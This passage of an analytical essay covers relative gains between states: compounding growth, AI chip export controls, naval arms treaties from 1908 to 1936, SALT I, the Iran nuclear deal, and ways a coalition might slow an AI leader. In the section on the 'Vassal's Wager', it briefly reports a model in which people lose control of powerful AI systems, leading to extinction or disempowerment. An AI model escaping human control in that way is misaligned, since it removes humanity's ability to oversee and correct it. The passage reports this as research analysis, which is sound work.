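| 20 | 20% | 5% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 20% | 15% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | 25% | Any value |

A government that looks only a year ahead will therefore accept deals that a more patient one would refuse. Patience similarly makes peace harder to keep in the models of preventive war.

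Access to the leader's technology can also change the answer, because it may make the follower's whole economy grow faster, as well as its gain from the deal. Suppose the follower already has 50 units of resources, and the deal raises its growth rate from 5% to 6%. Over ten years this adds about 8.7 units to what the 50 would have become, which is more than the deal's direct gain. The follower then accepts if k is below 0.56.

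Outside protection can lower the follower's k. If a strong ally guarantees the follower's security and k falls to 0.1, the ten-year deal becomes acceptable. Over 20 years, even 0.1 is too high, so k would have to fall further and the follower would have to trust the guarantee for longer.

Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, argues against refusing for a different reason. A state can respond to a rival's larger gain by arming, and it is still better off trading if this uses up less than its entire gain from trade. In the original deal, the follower could match the leader's extra military spending unless the leader put more than two thirds of its gain of 6 into arms. Morrow concludes that relative gains should not block trade even between rivals, unless they divide the gains very unequally or spend a large fraction of them on their militaries.

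Compounding can produce the highly unequal division of gains that Morrow treats as an exception. After 10 years, the follower can match the leader only if the leader spends less than 15% of its gain on arms. After 20 years, the limit is about 3%, which is close to the share of national output that the United States spends on its military.

The two sides could also divide the initial gain differently. For the two to be equal after ten years, the follower would need about 8.2 of the 10 units at the start. Each side would then have 13.5, for a total of 27 instead of 51, because more of the gain would have gone to the slower-growing side. Leaving the resources with the leader and having it pay the follower later would be more efficient, but a promise to pay later is subject to the commitment problem.

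### What refusal costs the follower

Grieco's formula uses the difference between two states' gains. In the balance-of-power models, a state's safety depends on its share of all resources. The same gains can therefore leave a state better off by one measure and worse off by the other.

Suppose a leader starts with 100 units and a follower with 50, and their resources grow at 20% and 5% a year, compounded continuously. A deal would give the leader 6 more units at the start and the follower 4. After ten years without the deal, the leader has 739 units and the follower 82, a ratio of 9.0 to 1. With the deal, they have 783 and 89, a ratio of 8.8 to 1. The follower's relative position is slightly better with the deal, even though by then the deal has added 44.3 units to the leader's total and only 6.6 to the follower's, because the initial gain was 8% of the follower's resources and 6% of the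 leader's. The leader pulls away in both cases because it grows faster.

A follower with more than two thirds of the leader's resources would lose ground from the same deal. A smaller follower would also lose ground if the deal made the leader grow faster. For instance, if the leader's growth rate rose from 20% to 21%, the leader would have 9.7 times the follower's resources after ten years. The follower therefore needs to know how a deal would change the growth gap, which may matter far more than how the two sides divide the immediate gains.

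Refusal helps only if it deprives the leader of something. If the leader can make the same deal with another country, a follower that refuses gains nothing and still faces a leader with an extra 44.3. In Grieco's terms, the follower's U is −44.3k if it refuses and 6.6 − 37.7k if it accepts, so accepting is better whatever its k. This is a stronger form of Lieshout's objection, because the follower may end up worse off without a deal than it is now.

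### Whether states and publics act on relative gains

Grieco cites several European cases. According to studies available at the time, a first attempt at economic and monetary union failed between 1972 and 1976 partly because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining disproportionately. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through most of the 1950s and 1960s, then came to support it as it worried less about its share of the gains relative to Sweden's.

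These were friendly states, which supports Grieco's claim that k stays above zero among allies. But a government that complains about a partner's larger gain may be bargaining for a better share. That explanation fits Norway's change of mind as well as fear of Swedish power does, and Norway had little reason to fear Sweden in the 1960s.

Germany's rivals mostly kept trading with it before 1914, even though the danger of war was real. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, predicted that fear of a rival gaining more would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War either. When there are several great powers and alliances can change, a state can rarely make itself safer by trading less. Liberman also expected the countries that threatened each other most to gain almost equally from trade, and warned that economic conflict could make a rival more dangerous. American limits on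 chip sales to China are a clear exception to the prediction about cooperation, although the two countries still trade heavily in other goods.

Surveys and experiments give some idea of what individuals want. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, a survey experiment Yeung and Quek ran during the trade war between China and the United States, found that when both countries stand to gain from a trade policy, people want their own to gain more. *Motivations for choice the salience of relative gains in international politics* reports that the weight people give to relative gains varies with their beliefs, the opponent and the situation, and that people often choose on other grounds, such as fairness.

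This variation fits Powell's argument better than it fits a fixed preference for being ahead. But it is only indirect evidence about governments, which have their own information and hear from exporters as well as voters. None of this research tests whether people or states anticipate compounding. Someone who objects to a split of 6 and 4 today may not have considered that it could grow to 44.3 and 6.6 in ten years.

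### Selling chips and sharing models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the restrictions. That summer it allowed H20 sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

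In this dispute the leader is the seller, and it worries about how much the buyer will gain. Supporters of sales argue that the revenue funds American research, and that Chinese developers who rely on American chips buy less from Chinese chipmakers. Opponents reply that China is short of computing power, so each chip helps Chinese AI more than the revenue from it helps the United States. The revenue charge does not resolve this disagreement, because it mostly moves money from Nvidia to the American government without changing what China gains.

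Both arguments concern growth rates. Suppose a sale of chips is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. If the American gain grows at 5% a year and the Chinese gain at 20%, the earlier example applies with the roles reversed, and over ten years the United States should sell only if its k is below 0.17. But chips also become obsolete. If China's gain instead loses value at a continuous rate of 30% a year and the chips bring it no other benefit, that gain is worth 1.3 after five years, while the American gain has grown to 5.1. The sale is dangerous mainly if China can turn a few years of computing power into lasting advantages, such as better models, trained engineers or revenue for the next purchase.

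In January 2026, the American government published rules that limited chip sales to China relative to sales at home. For each chip covered, sellers could ship to China no more than half of the computing power they shipped to American customers. Both countries' purchases can still grow under this limit, which does not cover how either country uses the chips.

In 2025 Chinese officials urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, citing security risks, while the government also wanted its own chipmakers to grow. This resembles a follower refusing a gain that might strengthen a rival. It also shows that a follower may refuse a gain so that it can grow faster later, a motive that Grieco's formula leaves out.

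The American government has mostly favoured giving allies access. Since July 2025 it has promoted exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. An ally that uses a leading model may grow faster, and by the earlier arithmetic faster growth can outweigh a large gap in the immediate gains. But if the ally can use the model only through an American company's service, it loses the model when access ends. A country that reorganised its industry around such a service would grow faster but lose bargaining power, so an ally might reasonably prefer a somewhat weaker open model that it could run itself.

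### Rivalry inside a restraining coalition

States that want to restrain a fast grower also compare their gains with one another. Suppose the leader offers the same deal separately to two followers, B and C. Each compares its gain with the average gain of the other two countries, looks ten years ahead and has a k of 0.3. The table gives B's U for each combination of choices:

| | C refuses | C accepts |
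|---|---|---|
| B refuses | 0 | −7.6 |
| B accepts | 1.9 | −5.7 |

B and C each do better by accepting, whatever the other does. Both therefore accept and end up at −5.7, although each would have been at 0 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With two followers, it arises here for any k between about 0.16 and 0.42. A more sensitive pair would refuse without an agreement, and a less sensitive pair would be content to accept.

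Concern for relative gains gives the followers a reason to restrain the leader, but it also helps the leader divide them. B has reason to accept the leader's offer partly because it would gain a lead over C, and partly because it fears that C will get ahead if it refuses. A leader could exploit this by offering early access to one member of a coalition and letting the others find out.

Lieshout suggests that states are most sensitive to each other's gains when they are close together and similar in power. If so, neighbouring followers of about equal size may watch one another more closely than they watch a distant leader that is already far ahead. The leader's growth would make this worse, because the followers would become less sensitive to its gains while remaining just as sensitive to one another's.

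Friendly countries have already objected to unequal access to AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips and the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. Eighteen allies were in the most favoured group. Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO and the European Union, were in the middle group, and the European Commission objected that the rule treated EU members differently from one another. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

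## Arms treaties that limit the rate of building

A state can try to negotiate limits on what a fast-growing rival builds instead of refusing to trade with it. Most arms treaties set a stock limit, which caps how many ships or missiles each side may hold. A rate limit caps how many each side may add in a given time. Some of the best examples of both are naval, because battleships took years to build and governments usually announced them in advance.

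### What a rate limit does

Suppose one navy has 20 battleships and another has 12. Five years later, the result depends on the rule they follow:

| Rule | Larger fleet | Smaller fleet | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 20 | 12 | 1.67 | 8 |
| Each adds 4 ships a year | 40 | 32 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Each grows by 10% a year | 32 | 19 | 1.67 | 13 |
| The larger adds 5 a year, the smaller 3 | 45 | 27 | 1.67 | 18 |

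A treaty that lets both sides build the same number of ships favours the smaller side, because four ships add a third to a fleet of 12 but only a fifth to a fleet of 20. If both fleets may grow by the same percentage, or neither side may build at all, the ratio between them stays constant. In general, the ratio between the fleets moves towards the ratio between their building rates.

Who gains from a rate limit also depends on how navies fight. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, said in a March 1912 speech (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*) that people compare navies by percentages in peacetime, but that subtraction is the right measure in war, because evenly matched ships destroy one another and the side with more ships has some left. By that measure, adding four ships a year to each fleet changes nothing, since the larger fleet stays eight ships ahead.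 But many naval strategists believed that a fleet two thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning. By that rule, the smaller navy has an even chance after one year, when it has 16 ships against 24.

A stock limit of 40 ships for one side and 32 for the other would allow the same fleets as letting each side add four a year for five years, but either side could build all its extra ships at once. A rate limit gives the other side time to respond. It also limits the stock in the long run, because ships wear out. If each ship lasts 20 years, a navy that adds four a year can't sustain more than 80.

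A fixed limit on how much an actor can build each year becomes stricter over time if the actor's resources compound. An actor that starts with 20 units and grows by 20% a year adds 4 units in the first year and has about 124 after ten years. If a treaty limits it to adding 4 units every year, it has 60 after ten years.

### The Anglo-German talks, 1908 to 1912

German naval laws set how many battleships to start each year, a number known as the building tempo. A 1908 law raised the tempo from three ships a year to four for the next four years, then lowered it to two for the following six, according to Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*.

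The rate of building had become more important since 1906, when Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that it made earlier designs obsolete. Britain's large stock of older ships now counted for much less. By the end of 1908, Britain had ten ships of the new kind built or under construction, and Germany had nine under construction.

That December, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the German ambassador that Britain planned to start six capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) the following year. He said it might start fewer if Germany slowed down. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, then drew up a plan to spread the same ships over a longer time:

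| Ships Germany would start | 1909–11 | 1912–14 | 1915–17 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the 1908 law | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Under Bülow's plan | 9 | 9 | 6 | 24 |

Under Bülow's plan, Germany would have delayed three ships by three years each and given up none, but Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, called it a "humiliation". He secretly intended to ask for more ships when the rate of building fell in 1912, and the plan would have filled part of that gap with ships already approved.

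The two governments also disagreed about how fast Germany was building. In January 1909, Grey told the ambassador that Germany might have 13 of the new ships by 1912, or as many as 21 if its shipyards worked at full capacity. Sondhaus thinks the higher figures were greatly overestimated. Germany had collected materials for two ships ahead of schedule but had started only one of them early, by a month. Britain ordered eight capital ships that year.

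Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who succeeded Bülow in 1909, offered to slow construction if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912 to explore a deal, but neither side would give the other what it wanted. According to *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on his visit, Britain refused even after Bethmann Hollweg made the promise of neutrality depend on who was the aggressor.

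The exchange would have favored Germany. It would have delayed some ships for a few years, and could have restored the earlier pace of building at any time by passing a new law. In return, Britain would have had to give up its freedom to help France, which might have left Germany free to dominate the continent.

Britain and Germany also disagreed about how strong their navies should be. According to Maurer's *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I* (1997), British leaders wanted to eliminate the German naval threat, whereas Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) concludes that the talks had no chance of succeeding. Britain wanted to limit the cost of staying clearly superior, and Tirpitz could block any agreement that Germany's civilian leaders might have accepted.

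### Churchill's naval holidays

In his March 1912 speech, Churchill announced how Britain would respond to German construction. Germany's existing law provided for 12 capital ships over the next six years, and Britain would build 21. Britain would add two ships for every one Germany added, and would cut its programme if Germany built fewer. This amounted to a conditional limit on the rate of building without a treaty, since Germany could choose its pace but knew that building faster would not improve its relative position.

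Churchill then suggested that both countries take a "holiday" from building capital ships in 1913, with Germany leaving out three ships and Britain five. His guide was a ratio of 16 modern British battleships to 10 German ones. If the fleets had started at those numbers, building the eight ships would have brought them to 21 and 13. The ratio would have been almost the same either way, but the holiday would have left Britain with a lead of six ships instead of eight. By Churchill's own wartime measure, the size of the lead, Britain would have made a small concession.

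Churchill repeated the idea in a March 1913 speech, recorded in Hansard as *Mr. Churchill's Statement*. He asked how any nation would suffer if nobody started a new ship for twelve months, and argued that faster ships and better guns give no advantage once every navy has them. That October he offered to postpone four British ships if Germany postponed two. Maurer (2014) reports that this would have saved Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

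The Spectator (1913) reported that the October offer excluded ships for Canada and any that Britain might need because of new developments in the Mediterranean. The Canadian government had planned to pay for three battleships. *A Naval Holiday*, a New Zealand newspaper report from the same month, said that German naval circles thought the scheme would collapse if Churchill could exclude these battleships. Their concern was reasonable, because Britain might have gained three ships while Germany gained none.

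Kaiser Wilhelm II responded to the first offer by saying that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Tirpitz feared that a pause would encourage the fleet's opponents in the German parliament. Many in Britain also disliked the idea, including senior diplomats who did not trust Germany to negotiate honestly.

Historians disagree about whether Churchill was serious. 1914-1918-online calls the later talk of naval holidays purely propagandistic, while Maurer considers it a genuine attempt to stop the arms race. Churchill admitted in May 1914 that he did not expect an agreement, but he still wanted to discuss the idea with Tirpitz, along with limits on ship size and mutual inspections. He also needed to persuade his own party to pay for the navy, which a German refusal would help him do. Both readings may therefore be partly right.

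Germany might have done better to accept a halt to new construction. In 1914 Britain had 45 modern capital ships built or under construction and Germany had 26, a ratio of 1.73. If Britain had kept starting four a year and Germany two, the ratio would have risen to 1.81 in five years. A halt would have kept it at 1.73, but Germany would have had to accept that it would not catch up.

A building holiday would also have left navies free to compete in other ways, such as by keeping more ships ready for action. According to Hansard's *Additional Number of Men and Boys*, Churchill told Parliament that this was the main feature of Germany's 1912 navy law. The active fleet would grow from 17 battleships to 25.

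### Washington and London, 1922 to 1936

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy stopped building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. They also agreed to scrap many ships and accept a fixed ratio of tonnage. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) gives the ratio as 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy.

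The ratio limited the tonnage that each of the five countries could hold after the halt. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, and Japan could have 315,000. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and a navy normally had to keep a ship for 20 years before replacing it. If every ship were built to the maximum size, the United States could have 15 and Japan 9. In the long run, the United States could therefore replace about three ships every four years, and Japan fewer than two.

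Japan had asked for 70% of American strength but accepted 60% after Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew it would settle for less. Still, the American economy was roughly six times the size of Japan's, so an unlimited race would probably have left Japan much further behind.

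*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why the treaty could work without inspections. Capital ships were huge, and shipyards usually built them in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could detect any serious cheating while there was still time to respond. The same governments could not agree to limit armies or air forces, because countries with conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

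The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the main navies began building cruisers close to the maximum size. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, Costlow (2022) argues that arms control usually moves competition into areas that a treaty does not limit. The publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, is often critical of arms control, but the cruiser example fits the argument.

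The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the halt in building capital ships to the end of 1936 and limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers and Japan 12, which gave Japan about 60% of the American heavy cruiser tonnage. But the United States agreed not to finish its last three before 1936, and until then Japan would have about 72%. The delay helped the two countries agree because it gave Japan a better ratio for several years without changing the final American limit.

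Many Japanese naval officers still resented having a smaller allowance than Britain and the United States. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new conference in London when the others refused it equality. The limits expired at the end of that year. Britain, the United States and France signed another treaty that restricted the size of ships and required the three countries to share their building plans, but set no ratios between their fleets.

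Japan then built the battleship Yamato in great secrecy. It displaced about 64,000 tons, and foreign intelligence badly underestimated its size. Spies could learn that a shipyard was building a battleship without learning how powerful it would be.

### The 1972 missile freeze

During the Cold War, satellites allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to count many of each other's missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972 after a similar proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964.

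The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build no new land-based launchers for long-range missiles for five years and to limit those on submarines. This left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The halt applied to both, but the Soviet Union had been adding more than 200 land-based missiles a year in the late 1960s, while the American number had been constant since 1967. The United States accepted the smaller number partly because it had more bombers, which the freeze did not cover, and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile.

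The two countries then competed mainly over those warheads. By the late 1970s, the United States had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles on land with missiles that carried three warheads each. It had also fitted 496 submarine launch tubes with missiles that carried about ten each. The same 1,046 launchers could then hit about 6,600 separate targets instead of 1,046. The Soviet Union also put multiple warheads on its missiles.

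The negotiators chose to limit launchers largely because satellites could count launch silos but could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. This left the number of warheads free to grow.

States sign arms treaties for several reasons at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds all three in the American negotiation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences and was part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) adds that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance from other states. If so, a treaty between two leading powers may help keep weaker states behind.

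### The Iran nuclear deal

In a 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran agreed to limit both its stock of enriched uranium and how fast it could produce more. It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and used only 5,060 of them to enrich. It also agreed to hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, a small fraction of its earlier stock, for 15 years. In return, the other countries lifted many of their economic sanctions.

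The aim was to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb. If W is the enrichment work that a bomb requires, s is the work already done on the existing stock, and r is the work Iran's centrifuges can do in a year, the time needed is

(W − s) / r.

A bomb requires about 5,000 units of enrichment work. About two thirds of that work goes into producing low-enriched uranium, so a country with a large enough stock of it has only about a third of the work left to do.

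| Enrichment capacity | No useful stock | Stock with two thirds of the work done |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 units a year | 3 months | 1 month |
| 5,000 units a year | 12 months | 4 months |

If the nuclear deal had limited only Iran's stock of enriched uranium, Iran could still have produced material for a bomb in three months. With a limit on enrichment capacity alone, it would have needed four. Together, the two limits could bring the time close to a year. The American government estimated that the time rose from two or three months to about a year.

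The deal was meant to gain time. Many of its limits would have expired after 10 or 15 years, but it did not last that long. The United States withdrew in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

### Why monitoring can be dangerous

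Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because states need to monitor it. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspectors how to attack the state they are checking.

In their model, one state can secretly build up its arms and another tries to detect this. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The first state will keep to a deal if

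δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × T − k.

S is the value the deal creates by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict, which the other state can use to reward compliance. T is what the first state would gain from new arms compared with being caught and punished. k is the cost of the effort, and δ is again the weight on the next period.

Suppose S is 4, T is 12, k is 0.4 and δ is close to 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the other state needs an 11% chance of detecting it. The required chance of detection rises to 38% if the chance of success is 20%, and to 71% if it is 30%. Weapons that take a long time to build are therefore much easier to limit.

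The deal must also be safe for the state being monitored. If inspectors could have a 50% chance of detecting cheating before they learned enough to make attacking that state worthwhile, a deal would be possible in the first two cases but not the third.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspections could also endanger Saddam Hussein himself, because the office that had concealed the country's weapons programmes also protected him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after it had ended its programmes.

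States can sometimes design monitoring that checks compliance while revealing fewer military secrets. In talks about medium-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At a Soviet missile plant, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether an outgoing missile was a banned type without learning the technical details of permitted missiles.

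The Iran deal also avoided some of the most sensitive sites. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Giving inspectors easy access to those bases might have helped the United States choose targets for a later attack. After the attacks of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

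### Conditions for success

Britain and Germany failed to limit their battleships because they could not agree on a ratio, even though the ships were fairly easy to observe and fairly slow to build. The Washington treaty limited the same kind of ship for more than a decade, largely because its members agreed on a ratio. It collapsed when Japan no longer accepted its share, although the other powers could still see Japan's shipyards. An agreed ratio therefore seems to matter at least as much as good monitoring. But the countries at Washington were also less worried about an imminent war and eager to save money, which may explain part of the treaty's success.

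States also need units they can compare. The Dreadnought lowered the value of every older battleship, and a missile with ten warheads is not equal to a missile with one. A count is most useful when a new ship or missile is similar to the one it replaces.

No treaty blocked every substitute for the weapons it limited, and perhaps none could. The Washington limits still saved money because cruisers were cheaper than battleships and could not do everything battleships could. The 1972 freeze saved less because adding warheads achieved much of what adding missiles would have.

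### Growth outside the treaties

None of these agreements limited a rival's economic growth. Churchill told Parliament in 1912 that Germany could spend the money it saved on "the development of her own prosperity", although German industry was already outgrowing Britain's. A limit on arms can therefore help the side whose economy grows faster, because that side earns a higher return when it invests what it saves.

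The larger economy can also build faster once a treaty ends. In 1940, less than four years after the naval limits expired, the American Congress authorised a 70% increase in the size of the navy, which Japan could not match. The treaties had kept the two fleets at a ratio of 5 to 3 without bringing the countries' shipbuilding capacities closer to that ratio. A limit on computing power for AI could restrain a country more than the naval limits did, because the same chips might add to both its military strength and its economic growth.

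## Ways a coalition might slow an AI leader

Only a few countries can make the most advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. Other states could therefore limit a leader's computing power without its consent by refusing to sell it what it needs. They could also threaten to damage its AI programme, or negotiate a slowdown that applies to everyone. They would have to act while they still hold a majority of resources, the condition on which Niou and Ordeshook's Remark 8 depends. Each state could instead join the leader and hope for good treatment.

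### Withholding chips and equipment

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory they use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If these suppliers stopped selling to a leader, the leader would keep its existing chips but could add few new ones.

Past trends suggest roughly how much this would slow the leader's AI progress. The effective computing power behind leading models has grown about 13.5-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of three. If the supply of chips stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, growth would fall to threefold a year. After three years, the leader's effective computing power would have grown 27-fold instead of about 2,500-fold. The true effect could be larger, because developers need chips to test new algorithms, or smaller,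 because they could move chips from serving customers to training.

A supplier with no competitors can impose such a limit alone, but one that the leader can easily replace needs a coalition. The Dutch government could stop ASML's sales by itself, but if South Korea stopped selling memory, the American company Micron would try to fill the gap.

Forethought, a research group, proposed in a 2026 essay that middle powers use this leverage to bargain. Middle powers are states with economic or technological weight but no frontier AI programme able to match the United States or China. The proposal is meant for democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would keep supplying the United States and support it diplomatically and militarily. In return, they would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. If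 the United States refused, they would sell their chips and equipment to China instead.

This bargain would narrow the growth gap mainly by making the followers grow faster. Suppose the American economy grows by 50% a year with imported chips and 30% without them, while the middle powers grow by 25% with American AI and 5% without it:

| | United States | Middle powers | Growth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
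| Middle powers supply chips but get no access | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| Middle powers withhold chips | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Middle powers supply chips and get access | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

In this example, an embargo and a bargain close the gap equally, but everyone grows 20 points faster with the bargain. The middle powers also have good reason to carry out their threat if the United States denies them access. However, the example leaves out China, which would grow faster if the chips went there, so the middle powers might slow the United States but turn China into another leader.

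The middle powers' leverage depends on both superpowers needing them. Suppose the United States holds 45% of all resources, China 30% and the middle powers 25%. Any two of the three can outweigh the third, so the middle powers can decide which superpower's side is stronger. If the United States grows 8 percentage points a year faster than the others, it reaches half of all resources in about two and a half years, or in one year if the gap is 20 points. After that, even an alliance between China and all the middle powers would be weaker than the United States. A leader might also build its own supply chain within a handful of years, and an embargo would give it a stronger reason to try.

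Forethought suggests several ways to make the leverage last. Middle powers could host data centres for American AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access, or buy large stakes in the companies. They could also use so much American AI that the companies would lose a lot of money by cutting them off. The companies might welcome such deals, since foreign customers and data centres would strengthen their position against the US government.

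More drastically, the United States could let its allies install "kill switches" on American data centres. The allies could use them if the United States broke the bargain after developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field). The United States seems to have little reason to agree to this. An enemy might also gain control of the switches, and allies might not dare use them if they expected American retaliation.

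Countries with the most leverage over chips would have trouble making a credible threat to turn to China. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan relies on American support to deter an invasion. Japan and South Korea host American troops. European countries have more freedom, but ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives the United States some control over their export. The essay itself says that selling to China instead of the United States is far outside what governments would now consider.

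The United States can also withhold chips from middle powers. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that new American rules in November 2026 required licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rules were meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres there. They exempted companies headquartered in the United States, so these countries could more easily host an American company's data centre than build their own.

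A leader could break up an embargo by offering one supplier early access to new AI and threatening another with tariffs or the loss of military protection. A supplier that resumed sales would gain the leader's business and favour, while the others would still bear the cost of the embargo.

### Siding with the likely winner

A middle power that doubts a coalition will hold may prefer to back one superpower. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes one version of this, in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI systems in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The state avoids the expense of developing a specialty that others need, but gives up the bargaining power that specialty would bring.

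Amadori and colleagues, in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, call this strategy the "Vassal's Wager". The middle power helps a superpower and hopes that it will respect the middle power's sovereignty after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This follows from their model of an AI race without international coordination, which predicts one of three outcomes:

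- One side wins a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
- People lose control of powerful AI systems, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- A state that is falling behind attacks first and starts a major war.

These predictions assume that access to AI capabilities largely determines every other kind of power. Once AI does most AI research, the best systems also improve the fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Amadori and colleagues say that outcomes would be harder to predict if progress levelled off before that point. Diffusion, or bottlenecks in factories and energy, would also weaken the assumption, because a lead in AI would then bring less power.

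A middle power that sides with a superpower benefits only if that superpower wins the AI race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war and then treats its ally well. If each of these had a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be only 24%. Even then, the middle power could not resist if the superpower later stopped treating it well.

Siding with the leader does not slow it down, and may speed it up by giving it more customers, chips and electricity. In Niou and Ordeshook's static model, no state would help another gain more than half of all resources. A middle power sides with the leader anyway if it expects the leader to pass half regardless. In that case, the best time to join is early, while the leader still needs support and will offer something in return. Each state that joins makes resistance look less promising to the rest.

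Amadori and colleagues recommend that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including a superpower, from developing superintelligence. The coalition would not have to choose a winner, but it would have to restrain the United States and China at the same time. The United States could press individual members to leave. Heavy penalties for leaving might help hold the coalition together but could also discourage states from joining.

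### Threatening attack or sabotage

China can do more on its own to stop an American lead than middle powers can. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang forecast that great powers will not let a rival develop superintelligence alone. They expect threatened states to respond with cyberattacks on the rival's AI data centres, or even military strikes. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and argue that it is likely and worth strengthening.

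Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming that the ones before it hold:

| Claim | Estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China attacks or sabotages American AI development and delays it by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

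Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that deterrence would slow AI development in this way. The estimates are personal judgements, and lowering each by 15 points would reduce the result to 11%, while raising each by 15 points would increase it to 48%.

The first claim is weaker if nuclear weapons would still protect China. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon in a large arsenal. China might also expect to copy American advances quickly enough to avoid falling far behind. In either case, it would have less reason to risk a war.

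China would also have trouble deciding when to act. Computing capacity and automated research can grow gradually, with no single step that seems worth fighting over, whereas a nuclear attack is a distinct event. Some uncertainty about what China would tolerate could still make the United States cautious, and China could show its limits through increasingly serious responses. But China has issued many warnings it did not act on, so American leaders might think it was bluffing.

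An attack that destroyed some of the leader's computing power would reduce its resources but might not change their growth rate. ChinaTalk put China's lag at six to seven months, so delaying the United States by six months could nearly close the gap if China kept advancing at the same speed. But China would probably advance more slowly, because it gains a lot by following American companies. The United States would also rebuild, so China might have to attack again.

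A threat has a more lasting effect if it persuades the leader to slow down. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China also limited its AI development. Both countries would then need a way to check compliance, since either could gain by advancing in secret.

China would have leverage only while it could still disrupt American AI development. The United States could move data centres underground or spread training across many sites, but this would be slow and expensive. Better security would make a cyberattack harder, though it could also leave China with only more violent options. Protecting data centres might therefore make a limited attack less likely but a larger war more likely if deterrence failed.

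*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three ways in which AI that matches people at most tasks might lead to preventive war. It concludes that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on such AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

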